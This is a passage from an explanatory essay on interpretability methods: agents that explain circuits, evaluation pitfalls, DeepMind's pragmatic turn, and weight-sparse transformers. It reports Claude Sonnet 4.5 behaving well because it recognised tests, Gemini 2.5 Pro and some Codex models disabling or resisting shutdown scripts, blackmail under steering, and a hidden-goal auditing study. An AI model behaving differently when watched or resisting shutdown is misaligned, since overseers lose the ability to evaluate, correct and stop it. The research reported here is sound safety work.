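One of the circuits calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. HyVE proposed that the first MLP detects whether a token is an x. To test this, it planned to swap the MLP's activations between x and non-x tokens and check whether the answer changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped. When a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE includes that hypothesis in the prompt for its next attempt. After three failed attempts, it stops and keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

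Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 parts to explain. The transformers had been trained to follow known programs, so the right answers were available. The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Language model behind HyVE | Category of part | Description of part | Purpose of circuit | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
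| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

Testing and revising the hypothesis helped more with some language models than with others. Removing the testing stage and keeping the first hypothesis lowered the score for the circuit's purpose from 83 to 69 with Gemini and from 75 to 65 with Claude. The score fell by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen.

Except with Qwen, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, and the tests had more problems. In one case, HyVE proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining features from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP and disable one neuron, which could show that the MLP matters but not that it combines features. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed.

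Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on ten parts of Meta's Llama 3 8B that are, or appear to be, involved in adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions in the main test, but here it often treated a part as a cause of the answer merely because the part's activations were correlated with the answer.

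### Agreement with published explanations

Most networks don't come with known programs, so an alternative is to check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuits. Two of them identify indirect objects, one in GPT-2 small and one in a small Pythia model. The other four choose a year later than a given one, complete acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and track what each of several boxes contains.

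The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's parts. For each part, it could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a part's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. In each round, it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. It used about 14 tool calls and four or five rounds per part. Claude then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the circuit's published descriptions.

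The agent's explanations came fairly close to the published accounts but seldom matched them completely. A one-pass system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't ask for more, did about as well. This comparison doesn't account for the agent's better experiments. For example, the agent replaced the two people in an indirect-object sentence with a company and a client to test whether a head responds only to people, which the one-pass system couldn't do.

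Matching is also a lenient test. GPT-5 only had to choose the closest of the published descriptions, so an explanation could contain mistakes and still count as correct. The circuit for comparing years has just two groups of parts, so a random choice would be right half the time.

Some of the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of the Pythia model as one that attends to the previous token, but the agent didn't find this consistently. In a further check on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The label may still hold for the sentences in the original study, but it is doubtful as a general description. In the box-tracking circuit, researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. In tests on 500 examples, some of these heads often attended to something else,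 or made the right answer more likely when patched. An agent that reported such findings accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answers.

A model's explanation can also match the published one because the model remembers it. When asked directly, Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit without any experiments. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so it would have been easy to miss that it knew the circuit. Its explanations still didn't match the published ones perfectly. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published work, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from a single example. Checking for memorisation wouldn't rule out this kind of guessing.

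The study tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing their results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance on the indirect-object task barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then dropped sharply. If Claude had relied only on memory, the noise shouldn't have affected its performance. But its steady performance with less noise could mean either that it partly remembered the answer or that it could still see the pattern.

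The study also proposes a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The study therefore uses the size of the change as a distance between heads, and a good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28 and the agent's averaged 0.03. On four of the five tasks tested, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. But the score measures only how the heads are grouped, so replacing every description with nonsense would not change it.

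### When no more counterexamples turn up

Stopping because the rounds have run out is not evidence for an agent's final explanation. Failing to find a counterexample is better evidence, but its strength depends on where the agent looked.

Even if 12 randomly sampled prompts that should activate a feature all do so, the explanation could still be wrong on about 22 per cent of such inputs. With that error rate, all 12 would succeed about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Lowering the 22 per cent to 1 per cent would take about 300 prompts without a failure. These agents' prompts also aren't a random sample. A language model writes them with the explanation in front of it, so it may leave the same possibilities out of both.

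Two features in Liu and colleagues' study show how this can happen. For the first, most of the 45 available examples from ordinary text contained the English word "the". DAFI then tried almost every token in the vocabulary by itself and found 22 that activated the feature, including the Italian words "nel" and "nella". The explanation "Italian prepositional articles" got perfect scores for coverage and boundary rejection, even though it leaves out "the". Coverage only tests inputs that the explanation mentions, and the boundary prompts evidently didn't expose the omission.

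The other feature didn't respond to any of the 255,994 tokens that DAFI tested individually. When DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". The first search covered nearly all individual tokens but missed every active input because the feature depends on context.

HyVE's results support the same conclusion. Of the four language models, Claude most often reached a hypothesis that its own tests supported. But its descriptions earned only 58 per cent of the available marks, so some of the hypotheses it accepted must have been wrong or incomplete.

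FeatureExplainer asks for varied revisions, so it searches more widely than a check that an explanation is hard to vary by small edits. It still can't show that no better explanation exists. The rule based on total surprise could in principle determine when to stop searching, but none of these systems calculates total surprise.

A more practical step would be to test the search for counterexamples. A researcher could give an agent the explanation "dates in March" for a feature she knows responds to dates in every month. If the agent doesn't find a counterexample such as "12 June", its failure to find counterexamples to other explanations is very weak evidence for them.

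## Judging an explanation by what it lets people do

A researcher could spend months correcting the explanation of a feature and still have nothing anyone can use. Neel Nanda, who helped explain the modular-addition network, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that once hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal. It now judges its work by whether it helps solve problems in AI safety.

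### Three cases that changed the team's mind

The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It succeeded, but couldn't say what the lower error would allow anyone to do. It learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this turned out to be mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

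In the second case, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found none. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers calculated a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and a prompt suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had only a very incomplete idea of how the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no better than the steering vector.

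The vector may also have carried something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Makelov and colleagues' work on misleading directions is a good reason to take the possibility seriously.

In the third case, Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When told that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, though, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted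 even with this instruction.

### Proxy tasks

A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can try on current models to measure progress towards a goal they can't test yet. If the larger goal is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, a proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind advises researchers to ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress on the larger goal.

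The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but the prediction should be about more than interpretability's own concepts. Showing that an SAE feature has some causal effect and seems to represent tests is fairly weak evidence. It is better to show that steering with a vector made from prompts about tests makes the model more likely to blackmail someone.

Judging an explanation by what it lets people do makes failure easier to recognise. The team gives an open-ended project about two weeks, then looks for a task that the findings help with. If there isn't one, the team recommends dropping the project or allowing one more fixed period. A new method also fails if a simpler one works just as well, so researchers should first try prompts, steering vectors and simple classifiers. A lower reconstruction error doesn't count as success by itself.

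The argument depends partly on the team's goals. Its priority is the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it thinks may arrive within two to five years, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. Someone who only wants to know how networks work has less reason to choose problems this way, but the team thinks they should still test their ideas on objective tasks.

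### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding. He compares partial methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can quickly show a programmer that several of her assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is well intentioned or because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

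His other argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Nobody knows exactly why the steering vector used on Claude works, so people don't have that advantage with it.

Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts, or use causal scrubbing, and then measure how much worse the model performs. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now and make them stricter as methods improve.

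One reader objected that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else, which backup heads and negative heads make hard in practice. The reader asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to give well-supported answers to particular questions. That seems a fair objection to the name, but well-supported answers about a model's mechanism could still be worth far more than a steering vector.

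Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach for guaranteeing that a model lacks a harmful behaviour, and the pragmatic approach for getting a safety measure soon. They rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deceptive models but less scalable. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet used a complete explanation to catch a large model deceiving people.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

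Gao's main evidence is a study he led, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

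They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed limit when they replaced everything outside it with averages over the whole range of training text. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' test, which used averages over sentences from the same template.

The circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

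One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels, which are single numbers that an attention head or the residual stream carries) and 9 connections. One neuron is active on both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. Gao contrasts circuits like this with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues needed to explain how a model identifies indirect objects, though he accepts that comparing different models and tasks is awkward.

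Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, sparser models are also worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to build a competitive model this way.

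*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Researchers revised the accounts of modular and group arithmetic to better explain the networks they had. Gao and colleagues instead changed the network until a simpler explanation was true of it. Their circuits show how a transformer could close a quotation, but an ordinary transformer may do it differently.

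They tried to connect the two with "bridges", trained maps between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. They prompted the models with text in double quotation marks, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but trained maps can mislead, as the false "carry" in Llama did.

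### Can the score improve without the understanding?

One critic of the pragmatic approach says that it combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. People who study a model's internals do extra work while competing with people who only need to improve a score. The critic expects that, over time, only projects that improve the score will survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The Claude case fits this description quite well. Another critic asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their discoveries would be useful for.

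Google DeepMind recognises part of the problem, giving the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss every lie by a more careful model. The team also says some researchers should follow their curiosity, although it thinks too many already do.

The best answer to the first critic is to choose tasks that require understanding. In one project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model it was trained from. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. The researchers guessed that the base model could also reconsider its steps but didn't know when to do so.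 To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports their guess about what training had changed.

Shortcuts aren't always so easy to rule out. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. But the investigators also had the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could reveal much about the goal. A good control would be to give the same task to people who don't have the explanation.

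### Tests with human readers

This control gives a simple measure of an explanation's usefulness:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy can mean the share of a model's answers that people predict correctly, or the share of its faults that they repair. If people repair 20 of 50 faults without a circuit diagram and 35 with one, accuracy rises by 30 percentage points.

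One way to judge an explanation is by whether it lets people predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to an input. In counterfactual simulation, they have already seen its answer to one input and predict its answer to a changed version of that input.

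Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the second kind of test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

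| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The 2-point gain is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and some of it may have come from the volunteers considering the question a second time. They became much more confident but hardly more accurate, so a reader's feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation works.

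The gain also depended on the follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the question included extra background facts, but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others were persuasive but misleading. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

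These explanations were GPT-4's own comments on its answers, so the results don't show how much an explanation of the model's internals would help. Studies of interpretability tools don't always measure whether people do better with the tool. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gave people 30 minutes to explore a news classifier through its SAE features. It used an open-ended evaluation so that people could use the tool in their own way.

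Even a large gain could come from something other than the explanation's content, such as readers paying more attention when they have more to read. One way to check is to give some readers a false explanation. *Predictive Credit* (2026) did this with language models in place of people, asking them to forecast how a change in the inputs would affect the results of small learning tasks. Their average error was 6.4 percentage points with only a description of the task, 3.8 with a true account of the mechanism behind the data, and 8.2 with a false one. The models evidently used what the explanation said, since a true one reduced their error and a false one increased it.

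Language models are cheaper than volunteers but may be poor substitutes for them. Hong and Roth also tested two language models as readers. On average, explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions people answered, a language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that a language model may predict the answer without using the explanation.

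An explanation can be true and still produce only a small gain, because readers may already have known what it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where they added little to what people could see for themselves.

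### A circuit that is good enough for one job

Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, while a list inside another list needs two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A later head makes the model write two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

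To see what this predicts, suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on every other token, and the threshold is 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | ] | ]] |
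| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | ]] | ] |

The real model made both mistakes. It got worse at closing nested lists as the lists got longer and the averaged signal weakened, and ordinary models of similar ability had the same problem. The explanation is very good for predicting which lists the model will close wrongly.

Suppose an engineer wants to repair the model. She can tell from the explanation that strengthening the signal or lowering the threshold won't work. The long nested list and the short flat list have the same average, so any such change that corrected the model on the first would make it wrong on the second. She would have to make the model count brackets instead of averaging them.

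But she can't tell from the explanation what else the repair would change. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified diagram of the circuit includes only four of them. Gao and colleagues also left out 59 less important channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. They checked the quotation circuit on ordinary training text and found that only some of its nodes kept exactly the same meaning. If the bracket channels also have other uses, the repair could make the model worse at handling code that contains no lists.

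The explanation is therefore finished for predicting errors in lists but not for repairing them safely. Calling it finished without naming the job would hide this difference. Predicting the errors also doesn't show that the explanation can't be improved, because a much less detailed account could predict them too. The engineer's problem shows that there is more to find out, and it gives her a reason to examine the other connections of those six channels.

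### What would change each side's mind

Google DeepMind says it would welcome any method, however complicated, that clearly improved results on an important proxy task. A striking example would be a circuit that revealed deception in a large model after prompts, steering vectors and simple classifiers had all failed to detect it. Much cheaper sparse models would also weaken the team's case, because it sees no sign that such methods will become affordable for the most capable models. If the team were confident that AGI was far off, it would feel less urgency but would still want regular tests of whether its work was useful.

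Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If circuits kept growing as models improved, and explanations kept scoring zero on the strictest tests, that would be a good reason to give up on full understanding. Gao's practical argument would also be weaker if steering vectors and other simple methods kept working on each new generation of models.

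The two sides disagree partly about what networks contain. Nanda's team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on understanding these rules. Nobody knows whether they matter for behaviour such as deception, or mostly for the choice between two almost equally good words.
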